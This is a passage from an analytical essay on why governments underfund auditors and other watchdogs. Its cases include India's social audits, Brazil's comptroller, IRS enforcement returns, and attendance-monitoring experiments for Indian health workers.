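Political stability therefore encourages governments to invest in their ability to tax and enforce the law. So does a shared need, such as defence against a foreign enemy, because rival political groups then benefit from the revenue whoever collects it. Inclusive political institutions also help, because a group that loses power has less to fear if the winner has to share. Besley and Persson also find that the abilities to tax and to enforce the law typically reinforce each other, so a government that neglects one has less reason to invest in the other. Comparing countries, they find correlations consistent with the theory, which they describe as preliminary. Causation could also run the other way, since weakness may make states unstable.

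The argument about tax offices plausibly extends to watchdogs, but it may not always hold. A new government could use an anti-corruption agency with its own investigators to pursue its predecessor, so an incumbent who is unsure of staying in power has reason to keep the agency small. But an incumbent who is sure of losing might prefer a strong, independent auditor, since it would be examining their successors. The choice depends largely on whether politicians trust the body to stay independent after they leave office.

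### The people who will notice the inspector

Opposition from the monitored adds to the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose that proper inspection by the invented chemicals inspectorate would force the owner of each of its 400 sites to spend $200,000 on safety, or $80 million in all, and would spare a population of ten million people $120 million in accidents. The country would gain, but each owner would have $200,000 at stake and a strong reason to hire a lobbyist, while each resident would gain $12 and have little reason to write to a legislator. The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

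Democracy Journal's *Enforcement* (2022), an essay arguing for more enforcement against companies, gives an American example. In the summer of 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, ran advertisements attacking the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for enforcing the law vigorously. In a poll that the essay's writers helped to run, supporters of more money for federal investigations of corporate lawbreaking outnumbered opponents by 49 percentage points. This is what Olson's argument would predict, with many people mildly in favour and a few organised ones strongly against. However, one advertising campaign doesn't show that lobbying decides budgets, and polls run by advocates tend to produce results that support their views.

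Enforcement sometimes even brings in money. The Federal Trade Commission spent $38 million on enforcement in 2019 and collected just under $144 million in civil penalties. The Environmental Protection Agency secured $1.05 billion in 2021 with an enforcement budget of $484 million. These are the essay's own rough comparisons, and the amounts vary widely from year to year. The trade commission took in only $7 million in 2018, but one fine against Facebook pushed its 2020 total above $5 billion. The figures are also averages, so Congress can't use them to tell how much the next investigator would bring in.

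Congress's accounting makes it harder to argue for funding enforcement. According to the essay, the Congressional Budget Office is not allowed to count fines when it estimates a bill's effect on the deficit. Extra money for enforcement therefore appears only as a cost, and a cut appears as a saving, even when the office knows the opposite is true. A legislator who would gladly fund investigators to reduce the deficit has no official estimate to cite in support.

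### Whether governments merely lack the evidence

A more innocent possibility is that politicians don't know monitoring works and would pay for it if somebody told them.

Politicians sometimes fail to adopt a useful policy because they don't know that it works. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, gives evidence of this, though not about audits. It reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. When the researchers told a random group of mayors that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

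But a reminder letter is about the easiest policy a mayor could adopt. It costs little, brings in revenue during her own term, and exposes nobody in her party. Every term of the inequality favours adopting it, yet most of the mayors who learned about the letters didn't change what they did. Persuading politicians to fund an audit office is much harder.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, follows 30 American cities that produced their own evidence by running 73 randomised trials of small changes to official communications, such as rewording a letter. The cities later adopted the tested change in 27% of cases. Stronger results did little to raise the odds of adoption. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had changed a letter the city was already sending or had required a new one, which suggests that inertia was the main obstacle.

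The inequality should probably also include inertia. Inertia implies that a government will find it easier to add twenty inspectors to an existing agency than to start a new agency with twenty inspectors, even when the evidence for both is the same. Better evidence on audits would help a little, but it would not sway a minister who has read the studies and would rather not have her ministry audited.

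### Too many audits

Cuneo and colleagues think politicians in well-run countries often order too much auditing. In their basic model, a government should audit an agency only if the chance of finding abuse, times the chance of successful enforcement, times the sum recovered, exceeds the cost of the audit. They then add the risk that a scandal will break if the government doesn't audit. A scandal hurts the politician even if it doesn't hurt the public, so she audits more often than the public interest requires.

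Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs $50,000, the chance of abuse is 2%, enforcement succeeds 90% of the time, and the government would recover $1 million. The expected recovery is $18,000, so the audit isn't worth doing. Now suppose that any abuse has an 80% chance of reaching the newspapers, and that the politician would pay $3 million to avoid the scandal. That adds $48,000 to the value of the audit, bringing it to $66,000, so she orders the audit, which also makes her look active.

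In 2015 Canada spent $23.6 million auditing its Senate and uncovered less than $1 million of improper spending. A new study by Cuneo and colleagues examines more routine audits. American local governments that spend more than a set amount of federal money, $750,000 a year since 2015, must hire an outside firm to audit them. The researchers used records from 271 local governments in New York State that had been close to the threshold at some point, and compared those just above it with those just below. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of an audit by 21 to 28 percentage points but had no measurable effect on taxes, revenue or administrative spending. Most of the audit reports contained nothing worse than paperwork errors.

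The study could not observe theft directly, and it measures the value of one more audit in a system that already has many. Abolishing the requirement might produce a different result, as Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge. But the finding shows that politicians aren't opposed to monitoring in itself. They seem most willing to order it when it applies to someone else, the cost falls outside their own budget and a free press might find the abuse anyway. Audits of New York's local governments meet all three conditions, while a national auditor's review of the cabinet's defence contracts meets at most one.

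A minister can also reasonably decline to fund an auditor because the money would do more good elsewhere. If a dollar spent on preparedness prevents $15 of damage, it is better spent than a dollar of auditing that prevents $1.40 of theft, although the two figures measure different things and can be compared only roughly. This defence is weaker as a description of how governments behave, since the United States didn't put the money into preparedness either.

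### Scandal and party competition

Politicians do sometimes fund monitoring and prevention generously, usually after something has gone badly wrong. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, Californians, who had ignored repeated warnings about their own levees, approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control, and Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and similar works. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign that even a catastrophe raises the political value of preparedness only temporarily.

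Party competition can have a similar effect. Republicans had long cut the budget of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, and Democrats were afraid to be seen defending the agency. Then leading Democrats began to present it as a way of making rich tax evaders pay. In 2022 their party gave it about $80 billion over several years, including $45.6 billion for enforcement. According to Democracy Journal, forecasters expected the money to raise $125 billion by 2031, and this time the bill's supporters could count the revenue as reducing the deficit. But when one party makes funding an agency its own cause, the other has a reason to cut that funding, and later Congresses took back much of the enforcement money.

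Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption has lasted much longer. In 1973 Peter Godber, a senior police officer under investigation for unexplained wealth, fled to Britain. Crowds demanded his return. The governor, Murray MacLehose, took corruption cases away from the police and in 1974 gave them to a new commission that answered directly to him. The commission had Godber extradited, and a court sent him to prison. More than fifty years later it still has over a thousand staff.

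The scandal explains when the commission was created, but its survival probably owes more to who funded it and whom it threatened. MacLehose was a colonial governor appointed from London, with no election to lose and no party to protect, and the commission's main targets were policemen. In 1977 thousands of officers protested, and some forced their way into the commission's offices. In response, MacLehose declared that the commission would not normally pursue offences committed before that year. The concession let many corrupt officers off, but it also gave the police much less to fear from the commission's survival, and the commission kept its money and powers.

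## How existing watchdogs are weakened through their budgets

Unlike Hong Kong's commission, many monitoring bodies have lost funding while keeping their powers. A government that wants less scrutiny can restrict a watchdog's budget without changing its mandate, and almost every step in doing so also has an innocent explanation.

### Five methods and the traces they leave

One way to weaken a watchdog is to freeze its budget while wages rise. Suppose a watchdog has $10 million a year and spends nearly all of it on the salaries of 100 staff. If wages rise by 4% a year, the same budget will pay for only 82 people after five years. An outsider can detect this cut by adjusting each year's budget for wages or prices, then comparing it with budgets elsewhere in the government. If every ministry had the same freeze, the cause was probably austerity, but if the budgets of the ministries that the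 watchdog audits kept up with inflation, somebody chose to treat the watchdog differently.

Late payment is harder to detect because the published budget looks adequate. The cash accounts show the dates of transfers, the share of the money that arrived in the last quarter, and the unpaid bills carried into the following year. It also helps to know whether the same treasury paid other bodies on time.

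An outsider can count unfilled posts by comparing the number of approved positions with the number of people in them. A general hiring freeze leaves vacancies everywhere, while a government hostile to the watchdog should leave more posts unfilled there than in the departments around it. Low pay can also cause vacancies without a freeze, because staff leave for better jobs.

A vacancy at the top is more suspicious, since the budget already contains the salary and leaving the job open saves almost nothing. Slow appointment procedures can explain a few months. After that, it matters whether anyone has advertised the post or nominated a candidate, and how long each temporary head lasts. (CAISI has had vacant leadership too.)

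The method that attracts the most attention is cutting a watchdog's budget soon after it publishes an embarrassing report. In January 2020 the Australian National Audit Office criticised how a minister had awarded sports grants before an election, and she left the cabinet within weeks. That October the government cut the office's funding in its budget, which the opposition called retaliation. But the office, like most Australian agencies, was also subject to an "efficiency dividend", an automatic yearly reduction in running costs that had begun long before the scandal. The auditor-general warned that he would have to do fewer audits and asked for more money, which the government provided in the next budget. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, and a cut clearly larger than the general rule would produce is much stronger evidence.

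### India's social audits

India's rural employment scheme, named after Mahatma Gandhi, guaranteed at least 100 days of paid manual work a year to every rural household that asked for it. The 2005 law behind the scheme also required villagers to audit it. In these social audits, trained local people take the official records to homes and work sites and ask workers whether they worked the days and received the wages shown. They then present the findings at a public meeting, where officials have to respond. Each state has a social audit unit to organise this, and the rules called for an audit of every village council twice a year.

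State governments ran the projects, so the units were supposed to get their money from the central government. The rural development ministry could give each unit up to 0.5% of what the scheme spent in its state. But the ministry also ran the scheme nationally, and it sent the money through the state governments, which had 15 days to pass it on. Each unit therefore depended on two governments whose work it was auditing. By September 2023, about halfway through the financial year, units across India had carried out only 14.29% of their planned audits.

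Karnataka's unit carried out 11,932 audits in the financial year 2019-20, 99% of those due, but only 5,154, or 43%, in 2023-24. *Monitoring, Social Audit and Grievance Redressal*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's report on the scheme in that state, reports these figures. Over the five years, the ministry could have given the unit ₹1.34 billion but released ₹511 million, and the state passed on most of the money 21 to 112 days late. The state government and the unit's director both named the missing funds as the main reason for the decline.

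Including advances and other grants, the unit had about ₹820 million for 37,938 audits, or some ₹21,600 each. At that price, the full ₹1.34 billion would have just covered the 59,862 audits due. The largest advance, ₹230 million, came from the state commissioner for the employment scheme, whose programme the unit was auditing.

Karnataka also weakened the unit in ways unrelated to money. The rules required the state to advertise the director's post three times before appointing a serving civil servant, but in 2023 it twice made such an appointment without doing so. The state said it wanted the appointees to put the unit's administration in order, but neither stayed a full year. Local officials also failed to produce records for 48% of the spending that the auditors were supposed to check.

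The problem of missing records can be cheap to fix. Sowmya Kidambi ran the social audits in Andhra Pradesh and later Telangana. In BehanBox's *Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA*, she describes how a senior official ordered the suspension of anyone who failed to hand over records within 48 hours of the auditors' arrival, and far more records appeared at once.

Madhya Pradesh looks like a worse case of underfunding. The ministry released no money to the state's audit unit in 2020-21 or 2021-22, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act in Madhya Pradesh* (2026). Only two of the 37 state-level posts were filled, because the state's finance department refused to fill the rest without more central money. The unit carried out between 31% and 50% of the audits due each year.

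But it also had unspent money. It began 2020-21 with ₹412 million and ended the year with ₹317 million. Its governing body had also decided in 2018 to put ₹300 million into a fixed deposit, where it earned interest but wasn't spent on audits. These balances gave ministry officials a defensible reason to send nothing. By March 2024 the balance had fallen to ₹8 million.

Kerala is a counter-example, since it received only ₹433 million of a possible ₹940 million yet raised its coverage from 22% of the audits due in 2019-20 to 99% in 2023-24, as the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Monitoring, Grievance redressal and Social Audit* shows. However, Kerala has only 941 village councils, so the ministry released about ₹460,000 per council over the five years, compared with ₹85,000 in Karnataka and ₹17,500 in Madhya Pradesh. Kerala's councils are much larger, so each audit there is presumably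 more work. Even so, the formula tied the money to the scheme's spending, while the number of audits depended on the number of councils. A state with many small councils could therefore receive its full share and still be unable to audit each of them twice a year.

### Hostility, neglect or austerity

In 2023 the opposition Congress party accused the central government of a "planned euthanasia" of the scheme by delaying money for the audits, as Scroll reported. The best evidence of something worse than a tight budget is that the ministry treated missing audits as a reason to withhold scheme money from states, while failing to pay the units that did the auditing. One campaigner, quoted by The Wire, said that the units in Karnataka and Bihar had received nothing for nearly two years. Kidambi writes that she complained repeatedly about late money during her time as director and never got a reply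 from the ministry, which a tight budget doesn't explain.

In BehanBox, Kidambi also makes the more serious charge that the ministry judged states by their politics. In 2025-26, auditors reported 169,719 cases of misappropriation in Telangana, which an opposition party governed, and 93 in Gujarat, under the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). She says states with working audits faced threats to their funding, while BJP states with hardly any findings did not.

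She is an insider with a long grievance, but the case counts are difficult to explain innocently. Partisanship fits the funding of the audit units less well, since Madhya Pradesh received nothing for two years when the BJP governed both the state and the country. The shortage of auditors also has a long history. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2016) had already found 57% of block-level posts unfilled in the 14 states with independent units. (A block is a subdivision of a district.)

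Rajasthan's case looks more like general austerity. In July 2024 all the state's regular block and village posts for social audit were vacant, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi's summary of the national auditor's findings. But the rural development department, whose staff ran the scheme being audited, had also abolished 14,898 of its own posts since 2020, more than half of its approved regular staff.

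This probably happened more through neglect than by design. The ministry gained little by paying its auditors promptly, and nobody punished it for paying late. But it must have known about the problem, because it was reprimanding states for the missing audits.

### Flagged money and recovered money

When auditors did find theft, the states recovered little of it. In the first part of 2023-24, social auditors across India flagged ₹275 million as misappropriated. After action on some of the cases, the figure fell to ₹95 million. The states had recovered ₹13.1 million, which is 13.8% of the reduced sum and less than 5% of the original. Some of these cases were only a few months old, but the states had recovered just 15% of the money flagged in 2021-22 and about 21% in 2022-23.

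A recovery rate can be low because auditors flagged money that was never stolen. In Kerala, auditors flagged ₹44.9 million as misappropriated, officials ruled that ₹6.9 million was recoverable, and the state got nearly all of that back. It therefore recovered 15% of the amount flagged, or over 99% of the amount ruled recoverable. The state government says auditors had often recorded breaches of the spending rules as theft, which is believable because many social auditors are villagers with limited training. But the officials who review the findings belong to the administration that has to recover the money, and they can raise its recovery rate by ruling that less of the money is recoverable.

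A state that reports no theft is more worrying than one that reports some. Gujarat, Goa and Meghalaya reported no cases in three years, and Nikhil Dey, a veteran campaigner for social audits, took this to mean that nobody was monitoring.

### The audit rules for the replacement scheme

On July 1, 2026, a new rural employment law replaced the old scheme but kept its social audits. The ministry published draft audit rules only on August 7, more than five weeks later. Under the draft, reproduced in TaxHeal's *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026 related to VB G RAM G Act* (2026), the central government would pay for the social audit units and their audits, up to 1% of the scheme's spending, twice the old ceiling. The head of the national auditor's office in each state would chair the unit's board. The state's top rural development official would sit on the board but could not chair it. States would have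 to recover stolen money within five months of the village meeting.

The deadline changes little, because the old rules already required states to finish recovery and disciplinary action within six months. Yet in November 2024, corrective action was still outstanding on 74% of the findings Karnataka's auditors had recorded over five years.

The new money is not guaranteed either, because 1% is a maximum. Karnataka's unit could have done its job on the old 0.5% if the ministry had paid the full amount. The draft sets deadlines of days or weeks for auditors and local officials but none for the ministry to release the funds, so the ministry that runs the scheme would still decide when its auditors get paid.

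A change in the payment system could make auditing harder in the villages. Kidambi says that units can no longer give advances to their field auditors, who often come from labouring families. The auditors have to either pay their own expenses and wait up to three months, or longer, to be reimbursed, or accept meals and transport from the officials they are auditing.

### Brazil's comptroller after the lotteries

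Brazil's federal audit office, the CGU, stopped choosing municipalities to audit by lottery in 2015, although the lottery audits had measurably reduced corruption. The draws had already become less frequent (Kömel 2023, *Monitoring and Delivering*), and from 2016 the agency selected municipalities by set criteria. Targeting high-risk municipalities should uncover more wrongdoing per visit, but it may also reassure mayors of towns rated low-risk. Under the lottery, more than 99% of municipalities could be drawn.

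In March 2026 Unacon, the union of auditors at Brazil's CGU, published an open letter titled *O desmonte da CGU ameaça o enfrentamento à corrupção no Brasil* ("The dismantling of the CGU threatens the fight against corruption in Brazil"). According to the letter, the agency has 2,285 staff, while a 2002 decree provides for 5,000. Of the 375 people appointed after the last recruitment competition, in 2022, the letter says 189 had already left the career. The union also considers the agency's 2026 discretionary budget of R$156 million, which excludes salaries, insufficient.

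The Controladoria-Geral da União's own account of 2025, its *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), is much more positive. It reports audits in 374 municipalities, 12% more than the year before, and R$40.6 billion in financial benefits from the agency's audit work.

Both the union and the agency's minister have an interest in how the agency looks. The union wants the government to honour a 2024 agreement and to protect its members' professional powers. A decree from 2002 is also a poor guide to how many auditors the work needs today. The minister wants credit for results. Of the R$40.6 billion, only R$525 million had an immediate effect, and R$33.5 billion consists of irregular claims for tax credits, identified after changes to the tax authority's screening. The minister's introduction also lists benefits of R$2.98 billion from a software tool that checks government purchases, but the chapter on results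 lists R$2.98 million.

The figure of 374 municipalities is hard to compare with figures from the lottery years. The lotteries led to about 190 audits a year, so the number of places has roughly doubled. But a lottery audit went through one town's accounts in detail, while much of the work in 2025 examined a single national programme in many towns at once, for example whether municipalities had reported school data correctly or whether pensioners had agreed to deductions from their pensions. Such audits can be very useful, and the union credits the agency's staff with a decisive part in breaking up a huge fraud against pensioners, but these audits give a mayor less reason to worry about his own contracts.

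The agency's own admissions of difficulty are the most reliable evidence, because it would prefer to look successful. Its staff fell from 2,263 to 2,200 during 2025, and it was still waiting for an answer to its request for 500 new posts. Congress had approved R$147.9 million for discretionary spending, but freezes and cancellations during the year reduced this to R$136.5 million. Spending on short training courses fell by about half.

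The cash also came late. The government first allowed the agency to pay out R$147.5 million over the year. A month later it cut the limit to R$110.9 million and put the largest instalments in the final quarter. That left an average of R$7 million to R$8 million a month, too little for fixed costs and old bills. The agency asked the treasury every month for more and still had trouble paying its creditors. By the end of the year the limit was back up to R$135.6 million, so the annual total doesn't show most of the shortage.

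These restrictions came from a decree governing spending across the federal executive, which points to austerity more than hostility. The longer record is mixed. Discretionary spending was R$99 million in 2021, R$149 million in 2023 and R$135 million in 2025, and the agency had slightly more staff at the end of 2025 than in 2017. The union is right that the agency is short of people and cash, but "dismantling" is too strong for these figures. The agency says its 2026 budget is a 2.7% rise, which is true only compared with the sum the government first proposed for 2025. The budget is 14% higher than what was left after the freezes, unless the government freezes part of it again.

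### Cutting auditors who bring in money

In 2025 companies paid the Brazilian state R$1.3 billion under settlements with the CGU, more than the R$1.06 billion it cost to run the whole agency. A government short of money has no financial reason to weaken a body like that. This is even clearer for tax authorities, whose audits produce revenue directly.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning et al., 2023) estimated the return on tax audits from Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records. For the tax years 2010 to 2014, each dollar spent on audits initially brought in $2.17. Audited taxpayers also paid more in later years, which added at least three times the initial revenue. Counting both effects, audits of people in the top tenth of incomes brought in more than $12 per dollar spent.

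The average return on audits could overstate what one more audit would bring in, because a sensible agency starts with the most promising cases. Boning and colleagues tested this by looking at the audits the IRS stopped doing when it cut their number by 40% over those years. The discontinued audits had returned more than the average, because they raised about as much money and cost less to carry out.

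Congress had been cutting the agency's budget during the same period. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2020 that the agency's funding had fallen by 20% since 2010, after adjusting for inflation, and its staff by 22%. Congress tried to reverse this with a funding increase in 2022, part of which it has since withdrawn.

In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed cutting the agency's budget again, from $11.2 billion to $10.4 billion, according to MeriTalk. They would keep the technology and operations account at about $3.16 billion, so the rest of the agency would lose roughly a tenth of its money. The proposal is not law, and the agency could protect its auditors by cutting other services. But if it cut $100 million from audits, the Treasury would lose about $217 million at the average initial return, and more in later years.

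The cut would therefore widen the deficit to the extent that it fell on audits, so austerity is a poor explanation for it. It is a choice about how much enforcement to have, even if its supporters call it a saving. They may have reasons other than protecting tax evaders. Audits take time and cause worry for people who have paid what they owe, and a legislator may sincerely think that the agency has too much power.

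### How Indiana's auditors got staff back

American state auditors lost staff more gradually. *In Hard Times, Government Watchdogs Are Often First to Get the Ax*, an article in Governing, a magazine about state and local government, compared staff surveys and found that total staff fell by about 7% over the decade to fiscal 2017, with 30 of 47 offices shrinking. Pennsylvania's auditor lost about a third of his staff while the state budget grew. New Mexico's office had almost no money left to hire outside auditors and often had to wait for the next year's budget to pursue a major fraud case.

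The 7% staff loss doesn't show that legislatures targeted auditors, because the decade included a severe recession and Governing doesn't report staff losses at other state agencies. The auditors quoted in the article say everyone praises their work but nobody wants to pay for it. This is plausible, but any agency would say the same about its budget.

Indiana reversed part of its cut. After the recession, the State Board of Accounts, which audits local governments in the state, had so little money that some local governments went more than four years without a financial audit. The board's head, Paul Joyce, refused to save money by doing worse audits. He asked the associations of local governments to pay more of the cost, because their fees had covered only a small fraction of it. They agreed to a new formula that raised their payments substantially, and the board was able to hire some staff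 again.

Local governments volunteered to pay for their audits because many need one anyway to keep their federal grants, and Governing found that private firms typically charge more than a public auditor costs. Joyce didn't have to persuade the legislature that audits were worth the money, because the local governments were paying for them.

Washington's state auditor had a similar advantage and was one of the few able to hire many more people. Fees cover the whole cost of its local government audits, and a fixed share of the state's sales and use taxes has paid for performance audits since voters approved a ballot initiative in 2005.

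## The low-capacity state problem

Indiana's auditors got staff back because local governments needed audits anyway and had the money to pay for them. A poor country may have no such source of funding. Its towns often live on transfers from the capital, its treasury is short of cash, and a good accountant can earn more in a private firm. It may also lose much more of its budget to theft than Indiana does. The low-capacity state problem is that the states that most need monitoring tend to have the least money, staff and enforcement power to do it.

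Foreign donors sometimes fund monitoring, but extra monitoring achieves much less if the state can't or won't act on what the monitors find.

### Why audits are worth most in the middle

Cuneo and colleagues argue that greater state capacity lowers one term of their audit formula, the chance of abuse, and raises another, the chance of successful enforcement. Officials steal more in a weak state, but the government can rarely punish them, while a strong state could punish almost anyone it caught, but few officials steal. Audits should therefore be most valuable in countries with intermediate capacity.

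This simplified example uses invented formulas. Let *c* be a state's capacity, from 0 to 1, and suppose the chance of abuse is 1 − *c*. To punish abuse, an auditor must find usable evidence and a court must then act on it. Each step has a chance of *c*, so the chance of successful punishment is *c*². Each successful punishment recovers $1 million.

| Capacity (*c*) | Chance of abuse (1 − *c*) | Chance of punishment (*c*²) | Abuse × punishment | Expected recovery |
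|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.032 | $32,000 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.148 | $148,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | $45,000 |

If an audit costs $50,000, only the country in the middle should order one. The weakest country has 16 times as much abuse as the strongest but expects to recover less. If its capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected recovery would nearly double to $63,000, and the audit would become worthwhile. At $10,000, an audit would pay for itself in all three countries.

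The peak is at exactly *c* = 2/3 because punishment takes two steps here. With three steps, each succeeding with probability *c*, the peak moves to 0.75 and the weakest country's expected recovery falls to $6,400. Each extra office that must approve a penalty therefore does the most damage where offices work badly.

Audits could even do harm in a weak state, because auditors may take bribes or extort money from the officials they audit. Cuneo and colleagues advise such states to strengthen their courts and protect independent media before spending much on auditing.

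The evidence for this advice is thin. Cuneo and colleagues collected 15 studies that measure the causal effect of government audits. Five are from Brazil, and most of the rest come from other middle-income countries, where audits generally helped. In an Indian public employment programme, for example, the expectation of an audit reduced misappropriated spending by about 15%. Some results from more capable states were less encouraging. Chilean officials responded to procurement audits by replacing some open auctions with less transparent procedures that auditors were less likely to check.

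None of the 15 studies comes from a low-capacity state. For such states, Cuneo and colleagues rely on theory and on a case in Kenya, where a World Bank forensic audit failed because nobody could act on its findings. The studies also measure different things, from hospital prices to mayors' vote shares, so their results can't be placed on a single curve. It is plausible, but has not yet been demonstrated, that audits work best in states with moderate capacity.

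The main evidence from a high-capacity setting is the New York study, which found that crossing the federal audit threshold had no measurable effect on local governments' finances. If audits had stopped towns from spending federal school money on their offices, for example, spending should have shifted from offices to schools, but the study found no such shifts. Since federal prosecutors could have pursued any serious theft, Cuneo and colleagues conclude that there was little to find. However, the local governments choose their own auditors, who may not have looked very hard.

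The model also treats capacity as one number for a whole country, but a weak local government may answer to a strong court. Puerto Rico's municipalities have relatively weak institutions, but the US federal courts can try their officials. J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits*, a review by a network of economists who run randomised trials, reports that Brazilian audits reduced corruption more in municipalities where a court had jurisdiction. Audits can also change capacity. Toral's *Internal Control as State Capacity* (2024) found that Brazil's randomised federal audits significantly affected the municipalities' own control systems.

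### Time clocks for nurses in Udaipur

In Udaipur, a poor rural district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, a charity called Seva Mandir did the monitoring and the government only had to impose the penalties. A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found the district's smallest public clinics closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse was absent. Seva Mandir had already halved teacher absence in its own schools by tying pay to attendance, and it persuaded the district administration to try something similar with nurses.

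Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster evaluated the scheme in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). At 33 randomly chosen single-nurse clinics, the nurse had to stamp a register three times every Monday with a tamper-proof time clock. Another 39 clinics served as a comparison. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended if she did so again. Nurses could claim an "exempt day" for official work elsewhere. Their supervisors at a larger health centre were responsible for both verifying these claims and docking pay.

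The researchers checked attendance by making unannounced visits to the clinics. From May to October 2006, they found 59% of monitored nurses at work on Mondays, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were less likely to turn up than the unmonitored ones. These figures come from only 265 visits, so the size of the early gain is uncertain. But an early gain also disappeared in a separate experiment at clinics with two nurses, where the charity monitored one of them three days a week.

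As the nurses stopped coming to work, they avoided the penalties because their attendance records showed more exempt days and "machine problems" rather than more absences. Some of the clocks looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall, and nurses told the charity that they would do this. The exemptions mattered more than the broken clocks because they needed a supervisor's cooperation. Official meetings had not become more frequent, but nurses increasingly reported surveys and immunisation work in the villages, which nobody could check. The health centres refused to share their own lists of exempt days with the researchers.

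In terms of the deterrence condition, the clocks raised the chance of detection, but the supervisors then cut the chance of a sanction to almost nothing by granting exemptions. They could hardly refuse the scheme, because the head of the district wanted it, but they were the ones who had to face the angry nurses. Exemptions let them obey the rules on paper and avoid a fight.

Patients put little pressure on them. Even when more nurses came to work, the number of patients visiting the clinics did not rise. Local households already made more than three quarters of their visits to health providers to private practitioners or traditional healers, although these cost more. A politician who fixed the clinics could therefore expect little thanks from people who had stopped using them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that more money would not help while the nurses stayed away.

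### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

The state government of Karnataka, in southern India, designed its own attendance scheme and intended to extend it statewide if it worked. Dhaliwal and Hanna helped it run the pilot as an experiment, which they report in *The devil is in the details* (2017). Of 322 health centres in five districts, 140 chosen at random received a fingerprint reader that sent attendance data to the state capital by mobile phone. Officials could then deduct unauthorised absences from an employee's leave. A deduction would cost employees money, because they could exchange unused leave for cash.

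They never deducted any. To do so, an official had to send the employee a notice, wait for a reply, use up her short-term leave, send another notice, get approval from a director in the capital and pass the request to a different department. In about half of the researchers' checks, the doctor in charge had not received the previous month's attendance report. The state government once forgot to pay its phone bill, which shut the system down for a while.

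Attendance among nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians rose anyway, by about 7 percentage points from 40%. Among doctors it rose by 1.4 points from 31%, too little to distinguish from no change. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that the nurses feared being seen as delinquent. Local health officials said they expected nurses to be present 23 or 24 days a month, but doctors only 16.

The officials had a reason to be lenient towards doctors. At the start, a fifth of the health centres had a vacancy for a doctor, and private hospitals paid more. Penalties might have driven more doctors away, and a doctor who comes to work a third of the time is better than none. The scheme did make jobs at the monitored centres less attractive. Fewer nurses, pharmacists and technicians joined them, so they had about 3% fewer of these staff than the other centres.

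Patients benefited somewhat from the better attendance. The share of babies with a low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 17.7%, although the estimate relies on mothers' reports and is only weakly significant. But women in areas with monitored centres also paid more to give birth and knew less about the state benefits they were due. Staff may have been making up for the inconvenience of monitoring by charging extra and keeping some of the benefits for themselves.

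The government dropped the scheme, with senior officials citing an inability and unwillingness at all levels to enforce the penalties. Dhaliwal and Hanna don't find the officials' fear of losing doctors entirely unreasonable. Lax enforcement in Karnataka partly substituted for salary, whereas a richer state could have paid doctors more and then insisted that they turn up.

### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

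In Gujarat, India, the problem was deciding where to send inspectors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator on an experiment covering 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The 2014 version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but increased their compliance only slightly.

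The regulator already sent its inspectors where they mattered most. It visited half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters, and that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection. A moderately dirty plant could therefore receive more visits without facing much higher costs.

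In simulations of Gujarat's pollution inspections, those that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random audits worked well in Brazil because mayors faced possible prosecution wherever the lottery sent the auditors, whereas Gujarat's regulator reserved its serious penalties for a few plants. A state that can punish only a few offenders has to choose its inspections carefully, because it wastes them if it inspects at random.

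Letting officials choose which plants to inspect is risky when the regulator is corrupt, because they can spare their friends. Duflo and colleagues found that Gujarat's regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Gujarat could therefore have gained more from better information than from more inspections. In a separate experiment there, pollution fell after the researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

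### The capacity trap

Weak monitoring and low revenue can each cause the other. If a state collects little tax, it can't pay for good auditors, prosecutors and judges. Officials then steal more and taxpayers evade more, so the state has even less to spend on catching them.

Suppose two countries are each owed $1 billion a year in taxes, and each spends 5% of what it collects on enforcement. The first loses 20% to evasion and theft, so it collects $800 million and spends $40 million on enforcement, which is enough to keep losses at 20%. The second loses 60%, so it collects $400 million and can spend only $20 million, which is too little to reduce its losses. Both loss rates therefore persist, even if the countries have identical laws.

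The second country could escape the trap by spending another $20 million a year. If training the investigators and getting the courts working took five years, it would spend $100 million before it saw any return, and then collect an extra $400 million every year. This would be an excellent investment, and a lender might even finance it, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the trap.

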